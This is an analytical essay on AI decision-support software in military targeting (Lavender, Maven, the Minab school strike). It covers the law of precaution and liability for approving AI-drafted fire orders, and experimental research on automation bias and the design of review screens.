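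A second system, Gospel, recommends buildings rather than people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new technology produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting.

The Israeli military rejected the account of Lavender, saying it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said military rules require an analyst to examine each target independently.

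Later reporting partly contradicts both versions. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, and had lowered the requirement to one at the start of the war. Such a rule means reviewers were supposed to do more than glance at a name, but it also means Lavender made predictions about people, which the military had denied.

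The experiment in which Israeli personnel were warier of software than of human analysts gives some reason to doubt reports that officers approved targets within seconds. But it can't show what happened in particular units in October 2023, when officers were making real decisions and commanders wanted targets quickly.

Both sides agree that Israel used software to produce leads faster and that a person formally approved each strike. They disagree about whether officers treated a Lavender rating as enough to make someone a target, how long they spent on each case and how often the software was wrong. The figures of 20 seconds, 10 percent and 37,000 names all rest on the testimony of six unnamed officers. That testimony is detailed and partly against the officers' own interest, which makes it hard to dismiss, but six people can't show what was typical across an army. The military has published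 no approval logs that would support its account.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

Officials have spoken more openly about the software in the Iran war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference on March 12 that Maven identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target. According to Klare, Stanley also said it generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

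A course of action with a unit, a munition and a direction of attack contains much of a fire order, so Stanley's description is the closest an official has come to saying publicly that Maven drafts orders in wartime. But he was speaking at the vendor's event, and he did not say how many strikes began this way or how often officers changed the software's proposals.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in a March 11 post quoted by CSET that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also wrote that AI tools can do work in seconds that used to take hours or even days. Both statements can be true, but Cooper doesn't say in either one how much time passes between the end of the software's work and the human decision.

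The campaign slowed after the first day. Central Command gave a total of about 5,500 targets on March 11, and the White House reported more than 13,000 for the first 38 days. These are rounded totals, so the intervals are approximate:

| Period | Targets struck | Per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 minutes |
| Days 2–12 | 4,500 | 410 | 3.5 minutes |
| Days 13–38 | 7,500 | 290 | 5 minutes |

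The White House said all 13,000 were legitimate military targets. Klare notes that The New York Times and other news organizations reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and critics blamed some of it on reliance on AI. But we can't tell why a clinic was hit just from the fact that it was destroyed. The staff could have used old intelligence, a missile could have missed its target, or commanders could have known about the clinic and accepted the harm.

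Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He considers the time for review "exceedingly small" and expects mistakes. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also doubted that human approval is enough. Their concern is plausible given the pace, but no public source gives the number of reviewers or the minutes they spent.

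### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had just begun sending pupils home because the war had started. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, identified by name at least 157 people who died there, 123 of them children. In April, an Iranian prosecutor put the death toll at 156, down from an earlier official figure of 168.

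The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which were lawful military targets, according to Just Security. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the adjacent compound, so the school was probably not hit by a stray missile.

The evidence points to the United States. An analysis of images and video in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile struck the cluster of buildings. President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no US official has offered evidence that it does. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, and Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

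#### What caused the strike

Within two weeks, unnamed officials had given reporters a fairly consistent explanation. The New York Times (2026) reported that the top finding of an internal military investigation matched the public evidence of US responsibility. The officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and attributed it to a kind of human mistake common in war. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), based on interviews with more than a dozen people, said the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

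Later reports described how such an error could go uncaught. Klare writes that the school had once been part of the base and that American intelligence maps did not show it had long ago become a civilian building. A July CNN article, also published by Egypt Independent, reported that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays an LA Times account in which the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It links the failure to flaws in two databases overseen by the Defense Intelligence Agency and to a delayed transition between them.

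Some of this is uncertain because almost all of it comes from people who spoke anonymously about an unpublished investigation. An official may also have reasons to blame an old database instead of a new system that the Pentagon is promoting. Still, outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation because several news organizations with different sources reached that conclusion.

#### Whether AI contributed

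The public evidence does not show that it did. Maven was in use that day, but that alone doesn't connect it to this target. Klare calls AI's role "unclear" but writes in the next sentence that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He appears to attribute this to a preliminary Central Command assessment, but the sentence is ambiguous and the assessment is not public. O'Connor mentions "an over-reliance on AI" among the causes given in media reports but doesn't name anyone who established it.

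People who blame AI for the strike may mean quite different things:

- **A model misidentified the building.** No public evidence supports this. The reported error was already in the military's records.
- **Software took the wrong record and put the school on a list.** This is possible, and it is what Klare's sentence suggests, but an analyst could have taken the same record and done the same.
- **The software made so many strikes possible that nobody had time to recheck this one.** This is also possible. Showing it would require knowing how long reviewers spent on the target and whether they would have checked more on a slower day.

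Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the strike with two earlier ones in Afghanistan. In 2015 an American attack on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and in 2021 another killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Because American forces made such errors before they had the current version of Maven, a terrible mistake is weaker evidence of a fault in the software, although this doesn't rule out that the software contributed in this case.

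The school also differs from the launcher in the counterfire example because it could not move. Its website had been online for years, so somebody could have found it months before the war. More time on the morning of February 28 would not necessarily have helped, because the reviewer needed a source that did not depend on the military's own records. A reviewer who spent 14 minutes checking only those records would have found a Revolutionary Guard facility at the right coordinates and no entry on the no-strike list.

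Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said software that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. For example, a drafted fire order for the school would have passed every automated check against the same database.

Software could also have helped find the mistake. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to examine. If such a check had flagged 5 percent of the 13,000 targets, examining those 650 at ten minutes each would have taken about 108 hours, or roughly 11 hours for each of ten analysts over the whole campaign.

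The military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the school strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarizes a September Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Pentagon officials say Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and can't correct the authoritative databases, so a person has to fix any wrong entry.

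These changes suggest that Central Command thought the earlier checks were too weak. They don't prove that the software caused the strike, because a military might also add a new check after a purely human error.

### Rubber stamps and earlier vetting

Critics of the campaign say that officers can't have meaningfully reviewed so many targets and must have approved what the software gave them. Nilza Amaral of the British research institute Chatham House worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. The experiments on automation bias make her concern reasonable.

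A defender of the campaign can answer that most of the first day's targets were probably not new. The United States has watched Iranian bases for decades, and staffs prepare files on fixed sites long before a war. If analysts, weaponeers and lawyers had already examined a radar station, the officer who approved the strike on February 28 only had to confirm that nothing important had changed, so a brief approval would not have been a rubber stamp.

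This is a good answer to the claim that 1,000 strikes in a day must mean 86 seconds of review each. But the Pentagon has not published the share of targets that staff vetted in advance, and the answer probably gets weaker as a campaign continues. By July, Cooper had told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of designated targets was "mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Any targets beyond that list had to come from newer work, which may have been faster. Klare writes that Maven can read damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

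Minab is a problem for this defense even on the first day. If the reports are right, the school was on the list because of old intelligence that nobody had properly updated. Earlier vetting protects people only if someone did it well and rechecked it recently. It also gives later reviewers a reason to look less carefully, if they know that others have already vetted the target.

Defenders also argue that gathering data faster leaves more time for judgment. Cooper said AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Whether it works out this way depends on how commanders use the time. Suppose a target takes an hour, with 50 minutes of gathering data and ten of judging it, and software cuts the gathering to five minutes. Three outcomes are possible:

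| Use of the saved time | Minutes of judgment per target | Targets per eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | 8 |
| All of it goes to judgment | 55 | 8 |
| All of it goes to more targets | 10 | 32 |
| Half the judgment time as well, for still more targets | 5 | 48 |

In the second row, the software greatly improves the review. In the third, each target gets the same attention as before, but if the error rate stays the same, the staff will make four times as many mistakes in a shift. The fourth row is what critics fear. The published target counts show that the campaign was fast, and officials have praised its speed, which suggests that much of the time saved went into processing more targets. But the counts don't show whether the review was closer to the third row or the fourth.

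Neither the charge of rubber-stamping nor the reply to it has been proven for Iran. For Gaza, there is at least direct testimony that some officers approved names within seconds, though the military disputes it.

### Records that would settle it

Most of this dispute concerns facts that the two militaries could look up, provided that their software stored them:

- **When each target entered the list, and when someone last examined it.** This would show how many targets staff had vetted before the war and how many of those files were out of date.
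- **Who or what nominated the target.** Investigators could then separate an analyst's entry from one that software generated.
- **What the reviewer opened, and for how long.** A file that nobody opened would rule out a careful review at that step.
- **How many people were reviewing at the time, and how many approvals each target needed.** Without these numbers, the interval between strikes says little about the time for review.
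- **How often reviewers changed or rejected a proposal, and why.** To interpret the rate, investigators also need an independent estimate of how many proposals were wrong.
- **What the strike actually hit.** Lewis considers the biggest risk to be that nobody checks afterward, because a military that skips this step can't tell whether its tools are helping.

The Minab investigation must already contain some of this information. According to the CNN report, Central Command received the findings in April, and officials then examined the matter further. An official quoted in an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck.

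Lawmakers demanded on July 13 that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November 3 midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). O'Connor wrote on November 26 that the findings were still unpublished.

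The Pentagon may have good reasons to keep parts of the report secret, such as how it collects intelligence on Iranian bases. But it could answer the main questions about AI without revealing much of that. It would have to disclose when someone last reviewed the school's entry, whether the note reached the person who approved the strike, and whether Maven or an analyst put the building on the list.

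## Who is responsible when an approved draft is wrong

An officer who approves a draft is responsible for the decision. Additional Protocol I places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and no rule lets them pass it to software. But the law excuses some honest mistakes, so a wrong strike can be lawful. Even an unlawful strike may not be a war crime, because war crimes generally require more than carelessness. An officer can therefore approve a strike that kills patients in a clinic without committing a crime, while the state still owes compensation.

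### What the approver has to know

The usual legal standard for a targeting decision is whether a reasonable commander, properly trained and acting in good faith on the information available at the time, could have made the same decision. Sincerity alone isn't enough. In the *Galić* case in 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information, so an officer can fail the test by not opening a file that was available.

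The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires decision-makers to assess the available information in good faith. Ezekannagha applies this rule to counterfire in the second part of her Lieber Institute article. Because software such as Maven makes much more information available to commanders, she concludes that they have to learn how these systems work, though they may still reject a recommendation. An officer could then be as much at fault for ignoring a warning on the screen as for believing everything the software shows.

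The duty officer doesn't have to check everything personally. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a paper supporting Canada's work on an international declaration, suggests that commanders should consciously decide whether to use a system, based on what it does, their training on it and what they know about the target. On that reading, the officer can rely on a well-tested radar without understanding its mathematics. Relying on a model's label is harder to defend if nobody has told the officer how often the model confuses launchers with fuel trucks, or if it is snowing and nobody tested the model in snow.

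Enemy artillery is always a military objective, but Ezekannagha accepts that a launcher's movement can put the status of the targeted location in doubt, which complicates distinction in counterfire.

On proportionality, Ezekannagha sees the largest legal risk in an officer accepting a recommendation because the assessment appears to be already done. HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, similarly warns that software may reduce proportionality to a numerical calculation. Yet Ezekannagha also lets units apply the rule through standing attack guidance, which sets the response for each type of target. Such guidance can cover military advantage fairly well, since the value of destroying a launcher may not change much overnight, but it can't cover civilian harm, because its writer doesn't know who will be near the target when it is attacked.

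Ezekannagha also wants operators to be able to edit fire commands. If they can't modify or override them, she writes, the software is effectively making the legal judgment, even if a person formally authorizes the strike. Her claim goes too far when the officer can still reject the draft. But an officer who can only accept or reject a draft can't change two rockets to one, and choosing less harmful means is part of precaution.

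### Whether a score of 0.94 is enough

The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives a strike recommendation from an ally's software at 2:47 a.m., with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. Analysts the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying the target. No procedure covers the situation, so the commander asks whether the ally's standard or their own applies, checks with the ally's intelligence staff and approves the strike. It goes well, and the commander thinks about it for six months.

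The score alone can't satisfy the duty to verify, and the law sets no percentage at which an officer may stop checking. If 0.94 is the software's confidence that a building is a command post, it doesn't cover who is next door or whether a smaller bomb would be enough. Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, six of every 100 such buildings are something else.

The law requires whatever verification is feasible. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats a check as feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. Under that test, the same confidence score could be enough in one case and too low in another. For a launcher that has just fired and will soon drive away, a score of 0.94 may be the best anyone can get. If the target is a building that a drone could photograph in four minutes, an officer with no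 urgent reason to strike should wait for the photograph.

The value of a check also depends on how often the software is wrong. In Wolf's example, a precaution halves the number of wrongly chosen targets. If 20 in 100 targets were wrong before, the precaution removes ten errors per 100 targets. If one in 100 was wrong, it removes one error per 200 targets, which may not justify a long delay.

Wolf also shows how the score a military requires affects whom its software flags. Suppose the software flags only people who have every characteristic associated with a fighter, and is right 99 percent of the time but misses half the real fighters. If the military accepts people with 90 percent of the characteristics, the software finds more fighters but also flags more civilians. Whoever sets that threshold therefore affects how many civilians end up in drafts before an officer reviews them.

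Wolf's comparison of costs and benefits simplifies the usual definition of "feasible", which is whatever is practically possible given humanitarian and military considerations. But it gives militaries a good reason to measure error rates, because they can't judge what another check is worth without them. The Cove suggests that legal officers first ask whether the evidence, independently of the AI, identifies a lawful target.

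### Duties before the approval step

Wolf argues that the duty to verify also covers the choice of software, the features it uses, the threshold and the method for locating a target, because errors can enter at any stage. A careful decision that a factory is a military objective won't protect anyone if the pilot then bombs a similar factory nearby. Wolf cites the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which NATO forces had mistaken for another building.

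Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine how militaries apply the duty of precaution through the targeting cycle, using reports about Israeli systems in Gaza as their case study. They argue that decision-support software already helps identify, select and nominate targets, which can limit or even exclude human judgment in legally significant decisions, so they reject the view that it is benign because it only assists people. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, notes that autonomous weapons act in the execution phase, while decision-support software can affect several phases.

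In the duty officer's case, a wrong label during target development undermines distinction, and a weapons list that omits the least harmful option undermines precaution. When deciding whether to approve the draft, the officer may see a civilian-harm estimate only for the weapon the software chose. During execution, there may be nobody watching for a reason to call off the strike.

The Israeli position is that later stages correct such errors. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, the military uses AI only in early intelligence gathering, and people later corroborate the intelligence and obtain legal review. This description of the written procedure could be accurate even if Dorsey and Bo are right about the procedure's effects. The main question is whether the later reviewers have independent evidence, because a lawyer who reads a file assembled from the software's output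 can check the reasoning but not the facts.

Past approval doesn't settle the matter either. Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify concerns the actual person or object attacked, so a commander can't fully meet it when activating an autonomous weapon. An officer reviewing a draft still has a chance to meet it. The Law of War Manual also lists rechecking previously approved targets at reasonable intervals as a precaution. It doesn't specify an interval, but two years is hard to defend for a building in a town.

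### The approver, the commander, the state and the developer

An approving officer's criminal liability depends largely on what the officer knew. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person commits the crime of attacking civilians only if they knew the targets were civilians and meant to attack them. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, concludes that an officer who believes the software's wrong label will usually lack that knowledge. Automation bias can therefore contribute to someone's death while also supporting the approver's defense.

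One scholar has proposed that the International Criminal Court (ICC) treat willful blindness as knowledge, so that an officer who strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it could be convicted. No ICC judgment had done so when Coco wrote. Causing excessive civilian harm is even harder to prove in such a case, because the perpetrator must personally have judged the harm excessive, and an officer who never thought about it made no such judgment.

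The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I sets a lower standard for holding someone responsible for an attack on civilians. Recklessness is enough, meaning that the person accepted the possibility of a result without being certain of it. The Yugoslavia tribunal followed this approach. Ordinary negligence is not enough under either standard.

The table applies both standards to an officer who approves a strike on a protected clinic full of patients.

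| What the officer knew or believed | ICC Statute | Recklessness standard |
|---|---|---|
| It was a working clinic | Liable | Liable |
| It was very probably a clinic, and the officer avoided finding out | Unsettled | Probably liable |
| It might be a clinic, and the officer accepted the risk | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
| Nothing suggested a clinic | Not liable | Not liable |

Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a commander can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. This rule is hard to apply to AI-drafted orders because software is not a subordinate. If the officer who approved the draft was misled and committed no crime, the ICC cannot hold the commander responsible for a subordinate's crime. The protocol is somewhat broader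 because it refers to disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility and covers breaches that are not crimes, such as some failures to take feasible precautions.

A commander can also be directly responsible. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters. The weapon then destroys a school. Where the law requires only recklessness, the general could be convicted as a perpetrator. A commander who has seen high error rates in AI-drafted orders, but still tells officers to approve them quickly, could be liable on similar grounds.

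A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier intended the harm. But there must be a violation, and an honest mistake may not be one if the staff took every feasible precaution. A military will find it difficult to argue that it took those precautions if one of its offices had the correct record while another used the wrong one. Even victims with a good claim may find no court able to hear it.

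**Developers and data curators.** Coco's 2026 article describes a data analyst who conceals a system's false positives so that a general can use it to commit a crime, which could make the analyst a co-perpetrator. A developer who merely tests the software badly has not committed a war crime, and manufacturers usually owe no legal duty of care to the people their weapons might hit. Curators who work for the military can still be disciplined for neglecting a database, even without proof that they intended an attack.

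### The accountability-gap argument

Critics of military AI argue that these rules can leave nobody to answer for a wrongful death. Applied to drafted fire orders, the argument runs:

1. Many people contribute to a draft, including programmers, analysts, data curators and officers, and none of them controls the whole result.
2. The software's output is opaque, so none of them can foresee a particular error.
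3. A war crime requires intent or knowledge, or at least recklessness.
4. When the draft is wrong, nobody has the required state of mind, so nobody has committed a war crime.
5. If nobody has committed a crime, nobody is accountable.

The first premise is true but not new, since a human staff also divides the work. The second is often false for drafts. A neural network's reasons for a label may be obscure, but an old database entry is easy to understand, and a commander can foresee that some entries will be out of date without knowing which. That knowledge could support a finding of recklessness, so the fourth premise doesn't always follow.

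The last premise is the weakest. Even without a conviction, the state may owe compensation, the approver may lose a command and the curator may face discipline. But none of these is quite the same as a court finding that a named person did wrong, and militaries often handle discipline in private.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller gives a different reply in writing about autonomous weapons. A soldier who kills a civilian by mistake also commits no war crime, so Heller argues that machines create a problem only if they leave a larger accountability gap than soldiers already do. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues in response that the existing gap isn't inevitable and that human and machine warfare can't be neatly compared, partly because people increasingly use software to make decisions.

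Heller is right that the gap in criminal law is old. The Belgrade bombing came from an intelligence error, and a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended against an investigation. It said the aircrew should not bear responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency. The United States paid compensation, and the CIA dismissed one officer.

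But the comparison has to include the number of strikes as well as the gap for each one, because software that increases the number of strikes can also leave more families with no one to prosecute. Ezekannagha also warns that poorly maintained procedures can cause "systemic noncompliance" even when individual commanders act in good faith, a situation that individual criminal law handles worst.

Several scholars would change the rules. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, would rather have courts adapt command responsibility and accessory liability than impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's proposal to hold designers, deployers and supervisors collectively liable if they knew of foreseeable harm. It also covers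 Gabriel Hallevy's view that some systems could bear criminal liability, much as corporations do. Coco rejects punishing the machine because it has no intent and can't experience punishment. Floridi's proposal is more useful for drafted orders because it reaches people who knew the risks but never saw the draft. But it could be unfair, since a junior engineer could share liability for a general's decision.

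### The moral crumple zone

The opposite problem is that people may blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure and so protect the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the critical water level, and the operators inferred from another reading that there was plenty of water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters and designers had left important information off the control panels.

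An approver could be blamed for a bad strike that other people's decisions helped cause. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that militaries nominally keep a human in the loop while incentives, automation bias and opaque software undermine that person's oversight. After a bad strike, the log shows the one person who approved it, but it may not show who set the pace, who chose what appeared on the screen or who postponed the database repair.

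A military could answer that the officer did have a choice, because nothing would have fired without approval. This is fair when something about the draft looked wrong, but much weaker when bad drafts look like good ones. If six of 100 drafts are wrong and the officer can't tell which, the only way to stop those six is to reject all 100, which no commander would accept for long.

A single strike can create both a crumple zone, where the officer takes the blame for the system's failure, and an accountability gap, where no one is held criminally responsible. A criminal court may acquit the officer because they didn't know the draft was wrong, while the press and the officer's superiors, who don't have to prove intent, blame the officer anyway. The people who could have fixed the system then avoid both conviction and blame.

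### A clinic and an old record

This invented case resembles the reported database failures behind the Minab strike. A building was a militia command post until two years ago, when doctors turned it into a clinic. The target record, which an analyst last reviewed 26 months ago, still lists it as a command post. In the spring, an aid group sent the clinic's coordinates to a liaison officer, who entered them in a database that feeds the no-strike list. The transfer from the database to the list failed. A data manager saw the error message but put off the repair.

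In October, the software drafts a strike based on a radio intercept from the same street. The draft shows a confidence score of 0.94 and no conflict with the no-strike list. The duty officer has 200 drafts to review in an eight-hour shift, or 2.4 minutes each. He or she approves this one after 40 seconds, and the strike kills eleven people.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have checked | What they would probably answer for |
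|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison officer | The building was a clinic | Whether the entry had reached the no-strike list | Discipline, if the rules required confirmation |
| Data manager | The transfer had failed | Which entries were missing | Discipline for neglect |
| Software designer | The screen left out the record's age | Whether officers needed it | Little under criminal law, perhaps a contract claim against the company |
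| Duty officer | Only what the screen showed | The full file, or a new drone image | No war crime; discipline if the rules required opening the file |
| Commander | A recent audit had found one in ten old records wrong | Old targets, before allowing strikes on them | Ignoring the audit, and possibly a crime if recklessness is enough |
| The state | All of this, spread across its staff | All of this | The violation, and compensation |

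The liaison officer knew the most about the building but didn't know about the strike, so that knowledge doesn't make the officer a war criminal. The commander is the person in the chain most exposed to criminal liability, despite not appearing in the approval log. The commander knew nothing about this building, but knew that some of the old records were wrong and had the authority to stop strikes based on them.

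The state would have trouble defending the strike as an honest mistake. The building could not move, so waiting four minutes for a drone image was feasible. The military already had the clinic's coordinates.

If the screen had shown "last reviewed 26 months ago" in red, the duty officer would have had a specific reason to doubt the label and a feasible way to check it. A reasonable commander would probably have ordered the image, so the approval would be much harder to defend, and discipline would be likely. The ICC's standard probably still wouldn't be met, because the officer would have known that the record was old, not that the building was a clinic. Under the recklessness standard, the result would depend on whether the officer realized that civilians might be inside and went ahead anyway.

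The warning doesn't clear the commander of responsibility, however. If 140 of the 200 drafts carry it and the officer needs four minutes to check each image, the checks would take 560 minutes in a 480-minute shift. The officer would then bear more of the blame because of the warning, without enough time to act on it. The officer could still reject every draft whose old record nobody had rechecked, which would save the clinic but let many real targets lapse. The commander determines whether an officer can do that without being punished.

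## Designing the approval step so that errors are caught

A red warning on the clinic's record would have given the duty officer a reason to check it, but not the time. A useful safeguard has to provide both the reason and the time, or move the check to when someone has time for it.

Researchers have tested many of the ideas below on doctors, airport screeners and paid online participants, but not on officers reviewing fire orders, so the results may not carry over. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and all four that didn't tested experts on tasks from their own work. Someone paid a few pounds to judge used cars has less reason to be careful than an officer whose mistake could kill a family, though the officer may have much less time.

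### Judging the target before seeing the draft

The screen could first show the duty officer the radar fix, the latest image and the map, with no label or proposed weapon. The officer would have 15 seconds to mark the object as a launcher, something else or unclear before the draft appeared. This could catch a fuel truck that the software has labelled a launcher, if the image is sharp enough, but it can't reveal people sleeping in a warehouse that nobody has photographed since Monday. For 200 drafts, the first look would take 50 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

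A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an experiment in which such features reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations of the advice did. However, they mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. Officers might therefore ask for the safeguard to be switched off even if it works.

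People who answer before seeing advice can still be swayed when it is bad. Participants in the simulated drone mission answered first, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology professionals, participants moved more than halfway toward the software's advice, further than a common benchmark for sensible use of advice, and they moved further under time pressure. An officer needs a clear image to form an answer worth comparing with the draft, because an answer based on a blurry one is little more than a guess.

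The first judgment is also a useful record. If the officer marks "something else" and the draft then lists "launcher", the software can hold the draft until someone resolves the conflict. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies similar logic to social science research, where people make key decisions before they see the results and so can't adjust a choice to suit the answer. The researchers did not observe how long reviewers spent or what they looked at, so the paper offers more support for the reasoning than evidence of the effect.

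### Sources, dates and contrary evidence

A draft fire order could show beside each field where the value came from and when someone last checked it. One tap would open the image or record in the same window. The approver would then see that the clinic's record is 26 months old, that software guessed a location, or that a label relies on a single sensor. Reading the dates might take five seconds, and opening an image perhaps 20.

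*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that people open evidence if it is close at hand. The study asked 208 participants to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each claim had two evidence documents available in the same window, and 64 percent of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sites, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked.

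Participants used 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones, so they could somewhat distinguish the two. But every group had access to the evidence, so the comparison can't show how much reading it helped. Participants also had up to five minutes per claim. The researchers had removed the source names, and some participants then treated documents containing statistics as more credible. An officer could make the same mistake by trusting a precise grid reference from an old file.

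Showing several sources can backfire if they aren't independent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a model that was right 75 percent of the time. Some also saw the model's separate assessments based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not these two assessments agreed.

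| When the model's advice was wrong | Rejected it, overall advice only | Rejected it, both assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| The two assessments agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| The two assessments disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants took agreement between the two assessments as confirmation, although the same model had produced both, and they made no use of disagreement. If officers behaved the same way, and 50 of 1,000 drafts were wrong but had two agreeing sources, showing officers the agreement would lead them to approve about six more wrong orders.

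If the analyst who labelled an image already knew what the radar had found, the duty officer's screen should count the label and the radar finding as one source. When assessments conflict, the screen should also show what the conflict means, for example "image shows no launch tube; this label has been wrong in half of such cases", if the unit has the data to support that figure. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, but they haven't tested this.

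### Whether explanations help

Trials offer little evidence that written explanations reduce over-reliance. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Decisions improved overall because the model was usually right and participants followed it more often, not because they got better at spotting its mistakes.

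Warren and colleagues compared explanations of the verdict, explanations of the system's uncertainty, and no explanation. They found no detectable difference in how often the three groups relied on the system, but the groups given explanations read less of the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83 percent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the other two. Someone approving a drafted fire order could likewise read its summary instead of looking at the picture.

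Studies disagree on whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier work in which explanations alone did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it, but *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognize when an AI was wrong. A better layout is not certain to help either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a review screen that spelled out a software agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

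An explanation probably helps when it points to something the officer can check. For example, "Label from a record last reviewed 26 months ago" gives the officer a reason to check the record. An explanation that justifies the draft, such as "Two rockets are suitable because the site is industrial", probably helps little and mostly takes up the officer's time.

### Alternatives, including not firing

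The screen could also offer a choice, with each option's expected effect on the target and on civilians: two rockets, one rocket, wait for a drone image, or don't fire. This might help the approver catch an unnecessarily destructive weapon, and it would include holding fire as an option, which a search of past strikes can't do. Comparing the options might take ten seconds. Warren and colleagues describe a related idea called evaluative AI, in which software gives evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one, but they didn't test it in their experiment.

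The list could also distract the officer. Someone choosing between one rocket and two may feel they have decided carefully, even though both options would hit the same school. The option not to fire therefore needs its own evidence, such as "no image since Monday".

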